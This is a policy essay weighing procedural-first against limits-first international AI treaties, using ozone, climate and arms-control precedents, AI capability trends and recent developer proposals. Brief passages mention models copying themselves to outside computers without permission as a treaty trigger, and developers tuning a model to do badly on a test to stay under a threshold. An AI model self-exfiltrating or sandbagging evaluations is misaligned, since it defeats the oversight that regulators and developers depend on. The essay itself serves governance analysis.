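The first agreement may also fix categories that later become obstacles. Castro (2014) argues that treating some countries more leniently may be necessary to get them to join, but can create incentives that make broader and deeper cooperation harder later. The 1992 climate convention listed the industrialised countries that would have heavier duties. Negotiators expected countries to move between the groups as they grew richer, but according to Bodansky and Diringer the division was very hard to change. The Berlin mandate and then Kyoto kept the division, which was the basis for the Senate's objection.

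The convention is the strongest evidence that a first step can cause trouble, because it set a division between countries that later negotiators could not change. An AI treaty could repeat the mistake if it exempted every country that had no leading developers when it was signed. Companies could move to those countries, and the exempt governments would have a reason to defend their status. The exclusion of military AI from the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue could become permanent in the same way.

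Finally, critics suspect that institutions come to depend on continued meetings. Officials build careers on a process, and they count another session as success when they have no other result to show. The renewed mandate in Geneva fits this suspicion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that treaty supporters feared losing the only forum that included the military powers. None of the cases clearly shows that officials blocked a limit to preserve their own process.

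A permanent body can make a regime stricter without waiting for a protocol, as happened under the convention on trade in endangered species. The convention began with rather basic institutions and no system for dealing with violations. In 1979 its members set up a standing committee, which gradually began to review individual countries and then started to recommend suspending trade with persistent offenders. Bodansky and Diringer say this measure has no specific basis in the treaty. But the convention already restricted trade, so the committee had rules to enforce.

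### How a first step can be built upon

The most common argument for starting with procedure is that it produces the information needed to set limits. The best example is the acid rain regime, whose 1994 sulphur ceilings were tailored to each country and depended on shared monitoring, although they were apparently close to what countries already wanted.

Downs doubts that a treaty is needed to spread information. News organisations and campaigners inform members and non-members alike, and he sees no evidence that states outside a regime reject stricter rules because they know less. The ozone hole was discovered without help from the ozone treaty, which supports his view.

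This objection is less convincing for AI. Anyone with the right instruments can measure ozone or sulphur, but companies hold the most important facts about AI development. Foreign governments may have no lawful way to learn how large a training run was, or what a model did in a safety test, unless disclosure is required. A reporting duty could therefore add more to what governments know about AI than the Vienna Convention added to what they knew about ozone.

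A reporting requirement would help produce binding limits only if the reports were good. Raiser reviewed the Paris Agreement's transparency rules and found mixed evidence for their effect. The information countries had submitted was poor and hard to compare. Raiser concludes that the agreement's success ultimately depends on national ambition. AI companies would have more to hide than energy ministries, so an AI treaty would need to specify what they must report and let someone check their reports.

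Expert advice is most useful to a regime whose members can act on it, as the parties to the ozone treaty can. The UN's AI panel does not advise a regime of this kind.

Domestic allies probably mattered most in the ozone case, where American chemical companies came to want international rules. An AI reporting treaty might produce similar allies in a different way. If each country had to collect incident reports, it would need officials to read them, and companies would need staff to write them. Developers already paying for this would have a reason to want the same rules for their rivals. But the chemical companies were responding to the prospect of national regulation, so a government could also create such allies by passing a law.

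### Whether the sequence is to blame

Differences in results between procedural-first and limits-first treaties may be due more to the problems they address than to the treaties themselves. Doctors send the sickest patients to hospital, so more people die there than at home, even though the hospital is not usually the cause. Similarly, states may start with procedure when a limit would be expensive, the facts are unclear or a powerful government objects. Talks on such problems would go slowly even if they started with limits.

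Negotiators chose procedure for these reasons in two of the cases. The Vienna Convention had no CFC controls because governments had failed to agree on any. Bodansky and Diringer report that the main dispute in the climate talks of 1991 and 1992 was whether rich countries should accept binding targets or only make pledges that others would review. In both cases, governments tried to set limits first and could not agree.

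Uncertainty creates a similar difficulty. Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion* examines whether uncertainty explains the climate regime's flexibility. If negotiators choose flexible rules when they know little about a problem, then anyone comparing flexible and rigid treaties is partly comparing poorly understood problems with well-understood ones.

Differences in how hard the problems were to solve weaken the defenders' evidence from the Montreal Protocol as much as the critics' evidence from climate change. *Addressing Global Environmental Externalities* (Libecap 2013) argues that leaders cooperate internationally when doing so serves their interests at home. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, so the Montreal Protocol may have come quickly only because the problem was unusually easy.

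The test that Downs reports has the same problem, because states that formed a small group with strict enforcement probably wanted deep cooperation before they signed anything. Adjusting for the number of members does not remove that difference, and nobody has assigned, or will assign, treaty designs to problems at random. Some of the 53% gap in depth may therefore come from the founders' willingness to cooperate rather than from the design they chose.

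Landmines partly avoid this problem because states dealt with the same weapon in two forums at almost the same time. They could not agree on a ban under the CCW's consensus rule in 1996, but many of them signed one in Ottawa the following year. The nature of the weapon cannot explain that difference. However, the states that had prevented a ban under the CCW did not join the Ottawa one. Changing the forum allowed willing states to act sooner but made little immediate difference to what the others would sign.

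Selection is therefore a strong reason not to blame the sequence for US and Russian refusals on autonomous weapons, or for the lack of a US–China cap on AI. It is a weaker reason to excuse the features that a first agreement passes on to later talks, such as a universal veto, a fixed list of exempt countries, or a mandate that leaves out military systems. Negotiators who can't get a limit into an AI treaty can still keep these obstacles out of it. They could let a majority vote decide later rules, though this might make states less willing to sign. Making exemptions expire unless states renew them would probably meet less resistance.

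## Whether there is time to move from process to limits

Even a first agreement free of these obstacles would take time to lead to limits. The speed and deadline premises concern whether AI development leaves enough time. For ozone, the fastest of the past cases, governments took 30 months to move from general duties to binding cuts. AI can change a great deal in 30 months, though how much depends on how the change is measured.

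### How fast AI is improving

The most widely cited measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculates it. METR pays professionals to attempt well-specified tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon indicates how difficult the tasks are. The model usually works on them for much less than two hours.

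The horizon doubled about every 196 days over METR's whole series, which starts with models from 2019. For models since 2024, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days when it revised its data in January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a doubling time between those two, at 4 to 4.5 months, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

The table applies these rates to the 30 months between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, starting from a horizon of 16 hours. That was the longest horizon METR thought its tasks could measure reliably before it extended them in November 2026.

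| Doubling time | Doublings in 30 months | Growth | A 16-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 4.7 | 25-fold | 400 hours, or ten working weeks |
| 4 months | 7.5 | 180-fold | 2,900 hours, or about a year and a half of work |
| 89 days | 10.3 | 1,200-fold | 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work |

These figures show how far AI can advance during even quick diplomacy, but a 180-fold longer horizon does not make AI 180 times as dangerous. An AI system could be dangerous because it deceives people or breaks into computers, and the length of the programming tasks it can complete is weak evidence of whether it will deceive people.

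Multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same gain in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons themselves are also less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human timings would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

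In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam makes the broader criticism that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released on tasks their own staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons projected from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

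If horizons doubled every four months, a constant 41-fold gap would only postpone the problem, by about 21 months. But Naam finds the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. Progress on real work has still been fast compared with diplomacy. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though humans remain central to the work.

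METR has also tried to make its tests more realistic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

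### A model of the two sequences

Whether a procedural stage causes delay depends on how much time it saves later. Suppose governments take N years to negotiate a limit and R years to ratify it, and a system that can verify compliance takes V years to build. If these stages follow one another, a limits-first treaty takes N + R + V years.

A procedural-first agreement adds P, the years governments spend on procedure before they start negotiating limits. Shared definitions and greater trust may then shorten the negotiation by n years, and existing reporting systems may shorten the work on verification by v years. The total is P + (N − n) + R + (V − v), so this route is slower than negotiating limits from the start only if P is greater than n + v.

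The values in the table are assumptions, with talks starting in January 2027.

| Sequence | P | Negotiation | Ratification | Verification | Total years | Limits apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits-first | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | January 2033 |
| Procedural-first, nothing saved | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | January 2035 |
| Procedural-first, n = 1 and v = 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | July 2032 |

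The savings depend on what the first agreement requires. v could be large if governments must register AI chips and report large training runs, because inspectors would start with a working system, but it is zero if governments only have to meet. The US–China dialogue might save some negotiating time by giving both sides a common vocabulary, but in its current form it would save very little time on verification.

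P also includes only the delay that the procedural stage adds to talks on limits. P would be close to zero if governments kept negotiating a cap after the reporting duties began, as they did with CFC cuts after the Vienna Convention. The speed premise is therefore a strong argument against waiting for a procedural regime to mature before negotiating limits, but a weak one against adopting procedural duties in the meantime.

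The model assumes that both sequences eventually succeed. If states would reject a cap in 2027 but might accept one after a few years of cooperation, the three years spent on a failed limits-first negotiation would be lost. Critics could answer that the failed talks would still produce a draft, as the ozone talks did in 1985.

### How long treaties take

Past treaties suggest that the assumed values are reasonable. The times in the table run from the start of formal talks, except for Kyoto, where they run from the decision to hold talks, and landmines, where they run from the invitation to sign a ban. All but one of these treaties set limits.

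| Treaty | Talks began | Months to signature or adoption | Further months to entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | 1921 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Partial nuclear test ban | 1958 | 57 | 2 | 59 |
| First US–Soviet missile limits (SALT I) | 1969 | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| US–Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles | 1981 | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Nuclear accident notification (procedural) | 1986 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
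| Montreal Protocol | 1986 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1995 | 32 | 86 | 118 |
| Landmine ban | 1996 | 14 | 15 | 29 |

The seven treaties with limits took a median of just under three years, compared with four years for negotiation and ratification in the model. But these treaties are not a random sample, and all of them entered into force. Governments finished negotiating the comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996 after less than three years of talks, but it is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states. The talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty, so the median excludes them.

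Ratification was quick when only two or three governments had to approve, as in the nuclear agreements of 1963, 1972 and 1987, so a treaty between the United States and China might be ratified in much less than a year. Leaving other countries out can therefore save a lot of time, but the two powers would still have to agree on terms, and negotiating the earlier agreements took between two and a half and six years.

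The naval treaty shows that rivals can sometimes settle limits on a major weapon in three months. Five powers agreed at a conference in Washington to cap their fleets of battleships, which were ruinously expensive. Battleships were also almost impossible to build in secret, so the powers needed no inspectors and V was close to zero. A training run is also expensive, but an outsider can't identify one by looking at the building that houses it.

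### What the forecasts imply

Forecasts of advanced AI range from next year to about 2050. They refer to different milestones, none of which is the point when limits come too late. The most alarming recent forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project. On 10 November they predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

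Others who take the danger seriously expect it somewhat later. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the same milestone slightly less than an even chance of arriving in 2027. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or a government's overthrow within six months. But the magazine adds that even in the AI safety community, most people expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

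These dates can be compared with the model.

| If limits must apply by | Limits-first (January 2033) | Procedural-first, nothing saved (January 2035) | Procedural-first, with savings (July 2032) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| End of 2033 | In time | Too late | In time |
| 2050 | In time | In time | In time |

Under the stark version of the deadline premise, the order of procedures and limits decides the outcome only if the deadline falls between July 2032 and January 2035. If it falls earlier, every sequence fails. If it falls well after, governments can choose whichever sequence is more likely to end in a limit, even if it takes a few years longer. Other assumed values would change these dates, but the order would always matter only for a limited period.

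Critics who think only two years remain therefore can't base their objection on the order of the steps, because a limits-first treaty at normal speed would also come too late. They have to explain how governments could negotiate, ratify and verify a cap in a third of the usual time. Limiting the treaty to two states would speed up ratification, and starting from an existing draft would speed up negotiation. Scher and colleagues have written a full draft so that leaders have one ready to adopt once they want it.

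A partial limit could also allow time to reach a complete one. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably give them a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The two governments could use that time to negotiate with other states and build the verification system, though they would first have to trust each other enough to stop before that system existed.

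On the gradual version of the premise, every year of delay does some harm, so it matters whether process or limits come first, whatever the date. By Mowshowitz's sensible test, a plan made under this uncertainty is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events take longer.

### Short takeoff

Many people who expect an early deadline also expect a short takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in months or a few years. They think AI will take over AI research and that each improvement will then speed up the next.

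Such a loop can speed up or slow down. Suppose one step of progress takes 12 months. If each later step takes 30% less time than the one before, because the AI researchers keep getting better, ten steps take a little over three years instead of ten years. If each step takes 30% longer, because the easy discoveries are used up or experiments need more chips than anyone has, ten steps take more than 40 years. AI could do all the research in both cases, so automating research does not by itself produce a short takeoff.

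The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

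METR also found no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. However, it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and said it was not confident in this conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check most of it, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That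 is a real danger, but without the evidence, governments deciding how urgently to act have to rely on METR's judgement.

The gap between individual and company speed is some evidence against a runaway loop. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But if the staff were even half right, most of each person's gain did not make the company develop models faster, perhaps because of time spent waiting for experiments or deciding what to try.

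Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the date at which AI automates research from the question of what happens next. He now expects automation much sooner than he did, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate into superintelligence. He breaks the feedback loop into three links:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in capability recently produced a large rise in useful labour.
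2. More labour produces more effective research. Progress has doubled in speed without a matching acceleration in computing power, which counts against the view that a shortage of chips cancels out extra labour immediately. The shortage could still take effect later.
3. More effective research produces more capable AI. Davidson finds this link slightly stronger than he had thought, since methods such as reinforcement learning yielded more than expected.

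The loop accelerates only if all three links hold, and the second remains the most doubtful. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports faster progress more strongly than it supports a short takeoff. Faster progress is already a serious problem for a treaty. If AI keeps improving at twice its old rate, the six years of a limits-first treaty would contain twelve years of progress at the old rate. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if the loop never accelerates.

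A short takeoff would also make waiting for proof very risky. In a slow takeoff, governments could see AI take over research, observe the early consequences and still have years to respond. In a takeoff of a few months, even the three months it took to negotiate the nuclear accident treaty and bring it into force would use up much of the time available.

### Whether limits become harder to enforce

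Critics add that waiting makes the eventual limit harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would verify their cap by finding and monitoring AI chips, which works because the chips are expensive and specialised, and the largest training runs need thousands of them. They warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it is that the chips spread, more companies learn to make them, and advances in AI research start to speed up further advances.

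Better algorithms add to the problem. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, if a procedural-first treaty saves no time and delays limits by two years, a developer would need only a ninth as much computing power for the same capability by the end of the delay. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller groups of chips. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a much slower one would cause the same problem later.

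The objection is stronger against some procedural agreements than others. If the first agreement only sets up a yearly conference, chips will spread for years without anyone recording where they went. If it requires manufacturers to register each chip and owners to report transfers, inspectors will know where to look when a cap takes effect. Registration does not slow the improvement of algorithms, though, so it would offset only part of the harm from delay.

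Delay may also make governments less willing to accept a limit. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, argues this with a game. Two countries each choose to hold back or race, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

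Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back. With fisheries or climate, the essay argues, the damage from racing accumulates until joint restraint becomes the best outcome for everyone, and cooperation gets easier. But racing to build advanced AI doesn't deplete a shared resource in the same way, and the leader's prize may grow. The essay's view of climate may be too optimistic, since the Antalya talks failed after decades of accumulating damage, but the point about AI doesn't depend on the climate example.

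The essay also contains the best reply, which is that the payoff of 4 for racing alone assumes the winner can control what it builds. If a hurried developer would probably lose control, racing alone is worse than joint restraint, and each country does best by holding back as long as the other does too. This would affect governments' choices only if they believed it, and shared evidence of AI failures could persuade them. A procedural agreement that made companies disclose such failures might therefore shorten the negotiation (n in the model). It would help much less if companies could remove the most useful evidence, as Anthropic did from METR's report.

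### How much a crisis can speed up diplomacy

Defenders of procedural-first agreements can reply that it is wrong to assume normal treaty speed, because governments move much faster when they are frightened. The best example is the convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours. Governments adopted the convention five months after the explosion, and it entered into force the next month. The drafters could work from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued the year before.

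But the duty to notify was procedural. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994, and it set no fixed technical standards. The incident channel that the United States and China announced after the attack on Hugging Face was procedural too, like the duty to notify.

The partial test ban set a limit soon after the Cuban missile crisis, and the final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks, but they built on five years of earlier talks. Negotiators also left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Leaving those out removed the hardest part of verification, since each side could detect the other kinds of test from a distance. Negotiators rushing to limit AI might likewise have to settle for a limit they can check, such as a ban on very large data centres, instead of the one they most want.

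In Syria, a crisis led to limits on a weapon within weeks. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States and Russia took 24 days to agree on a plan to remove the country's chemical weapons, and the last declared chemicals left the following June. The two governments could act so quickly because trained inspectors and a treaty banning the weapons already existed. The removal was incomplete, and investigators later concluded that Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

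Fear does not always lead to quick agreement. In December 2021 governments decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement, but they adopted one only in May 2025, more than five years after the Covid-19 pandemic began. They left the rules on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens, one of the most disputed subjects, to a later annex.

In the timing model, a crisis can shorten negotiation and ratification much more easily than verification, because leaders can sign a text overnight, but locating a country's AI chips takes much longer. Suppose a frightening accident cuts negotiation to six months and ratification to three. With no preparation, building verification still takes two years, so the limit takes effect two years and nine months after the accident. If an earlier agreement has already done a year and a half of that work, the limit takes effect after one year and three months.

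This is the strongest timing argument for a procedural first step, but it depends on a crisis that is serious enough to frighten governments and early enough for them to respond. Under a short takeoff, even fifteen months could be too long. The argument also assumes that governments will have registered chips and trained inspectors under the earlier agreement, and nobody in the current AI talks has asked any government to do either.

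## Proposals that put limits first, or tie them to agreed triggers

Outside the official talks, several groups have asked governments to register chips and train inspectors, usually as part of a cap on AI training. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would cap training from the start. Other proposals would let training continue until auditors object or a model crosses an agreed threshold.

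### The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues would control AI chips to enforce their ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and their permit rule, which starts at 10²² FLOP. Governments would locate existing chips through supply-chain records, compulsory reports, intelligence work and signs such as heavy power use, then move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, outside those facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

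If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of the permitted sixteen chips could break the permit rule, set at 10²² FLOP, in about a week, but would need around two years to break the ban, set at 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, which is less reliable than counting chips because a few people can develop an algorithm in private. Everyone could keep using existing AI systems.

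The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an executive council, and each could verify the other's compliance independently. Scher and colleagues want the council to be small so it can change the rules quickly. Other states would get security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and could face sanctions for staying out. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would disrupt the project.

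The ban might last for decades. Finke lists three of the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending it: experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work, there are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a single, globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, could expose secrets during inspections, and carries some risk of helping authoritarian governments. They think the treaty is still worth it because even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than governments tolerate from technologies such as nuclear power. Someone who put the chance at one in 100,000 would probably think the treaty isn't worth these drawbacks, and many officials may be closer to that view.

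### What the staged path concedes

Scher and colleagues call their treaty an "end goal" and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, because the political will for it is missing. Defenders of procedural-first agreements can fairly point out that even the strictest proposal has to start with procedural steps when governments will not accept a ban.

This approach allows for the possibility that limits are unobtainable at first, but it does not assume that process will produce them. The main difference from a framework convention is that the final text already exists. Governments that reported their chips at an early stage would know which cap the reports were meant to support, and could design the reports accordingly.

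However, an unsigned draft doesn't oblige anyone to take the next step. A government could accept the transparency measures and refuse everything after them, so the ceiling premise applies to this path as much as to a convention with a protocol timetable. Since delay also makes verification harder, the early stages would have to be short.

### Audits with the power to pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a middle course called a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

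An audit alone is procedural, since a company could submit to it and carry on. The power to pause makes the scheme a limit, though how strict it is would depend on the institutes. The existing institutes are government bodies, and it is unclear whether the American one would stop an American company, or whether the US government would let foreign institutes do so.

Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶ for its reporting requirement. One of the international proposals has several levels. Only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train them above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

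Compute is relatively easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Audits are supposed to judge the danger more directly, but the tests they depend on are immature. Small changes to a test's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that such evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

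### How a trigger turns a reporting duty into a limit

The conditional treaty would pause one developer at a time. A trigger can also bring a limit into effect for every state at once, without a new treaty, if the original text settles five things:

1. what governments must measure and report
2. the result that counts as crossing the threshold
3. who confirms the result, and how quickly
4. the limit that then applies
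5. how the limit ends.

Suppose a treaty makes member governments test whether their most capable models can copy themselves to outside computers without permission. If any model succeeds in more than one test in ten, a technical body has 30 days to confirm the result. If it does, every member must stop training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until the members agree that containment has improved. Until a result is confirmed, members only have to test and report. Parliaments don't have to vote again when the cap starts, because they approved it when they ratified the treaty.

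The Vienna Convention's duty to take "appropriate" measures against ozone damage lacked most of these parts, so governments still had to negotiate the Montreal Protocol.

A trigger removes the second negotiation and ratification, which together took three or four years in the timing model. Inspectors could also build the verification system while the treaty was still procedural. However, a trigger does not shorten the first negotiation, because governments have to agree on the limit before they sign.

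Triggers can also help states reach a deal when they disagree about the danger. Suppose one country would lose 100 if a cap ever applied, but thinks there is only a 5% chance of that. Its expected loss is 5. If membership brings it benefits worth 20, such as information about its rivals, it can expect to gain 15 and should sign. A country that considers the danger likely will also sign, because it wants the cap.

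### How a trigger can fail

By the same arithmetic, once the trigger is almost certain to apply, the sceptical country faces a loss of nearly 100 for benefits of 20. It will then want to leave unless it would lose more than 80 by leaving, or the evidence has convinced it that the cap is worth having.

It could also dispute the measurement. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer hard biology questions and still be no help to a novice trying to make a weapon. Righetti would start with evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make one with AI's help, and design tests from there.

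Convincing tests take time, so it matters who has the burden of proof. If the technical body must show that a model is dangerous, training continues while experts argue. A 2023 treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe, so a disputed result would stop training. The Montreal Protocol's 50% cut similarly applied by default unless a large majority voted against it.

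Companies and governments would also try to influence whether a trigger is met. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing a cap, whatever the condition was meant to achieve, and they would have the same reason to stay just below a trigger. They might split a training run into several parts or adjust a model to do badly on the test. A country that was behind in AI might instead exaggerate an incident to stop the leader. Using several triggers, such as training compute, test results and serious incidents, would make evasion harder but false alarms more frequent.

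Negotiators may also set the threshold too high, because parties are more willing to sign when they don't expect to reach it soon. Nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and in a short takeoff a model could go from well below the threshold to far above it before the technical body finished its 30-day review. The threshold therefore has to include a safety margin, which brings back the disagreement that the trigger was supposed to avoid.

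### Expiry and the right to leave

Governments may refuse any limit if they fear being stuck with it after circumstances change. Finke addresses this fear in his July 2026 paper by proposing a compute cap that runs for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members cannot agree on those conditions by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave early because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

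These terms make a cap easier to accept, but they give opponents a date to wait for. A deadlock keeps the cap in place for five years but would presumably end it after that, because members must agree to extend it. Kyoto's caps lapsed in much the same way. Finke also recognises that developers who expect the agreement to end could spend its last years preparing to expand, and that lobbyists could concentrate on the renewal decision.

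He chose a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead. But a short notice period weakens a trigger. Suppose the trigger is a time horizon of one working month, and horizons double every four months. A country whose best model had reached half a working month could give notice and leave the treaty just as its next model crossed the threshold.

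Past treaties have made countries wait longer before withdrawing. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, and Japan's notice in 1934 ended the treaty in 1936. The Paris Agreement allowed no withdrawals in its first three years and requires one year's notice. The United States still left, but because of the delay its first departure lasted only three months.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a more useful withdrawal clause, under which a country that gives notice while fighting a war stays bound until the war ends. An AI treaty could similarly keep a country bound if one of its developers was close to the trigger, when it would be most tempted to leave. The clause would probably make signing less attractive, and no country with nuclear weapons has accepted the 2017 treaty. A treaty could also penalize leaving, for example by cutting off access to chips, which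 would work even against a government that ignored its legal duties.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in November

On 30 November 2026, two of the leading developers proposed their own thresholds. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. The post's two main principles, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), are that the limits should rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can still monitor what a model is doing.

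OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words.

This measure would be a poor trigger on its own. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The company would also use other evaluations. It does not explain how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

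Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for American legislation. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to slow it down. The law would block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but he suggests no figures. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.

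Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment and was not responding to any incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He described the delay and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments and did not commit to making them permanent.

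### What voluntary limits show

These proposals help the case for limits in one respect, because governments can no longer assume that leading developers will oppose every limit. Two companies that would have to obey a cap accept its basic requirement, that a developer prove a model is safe enough before going further. Both have also stopped work for a time. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. American chemical companies also moved toward accepting limits before the Montreal Protocol, though only after they expected regulation at home.

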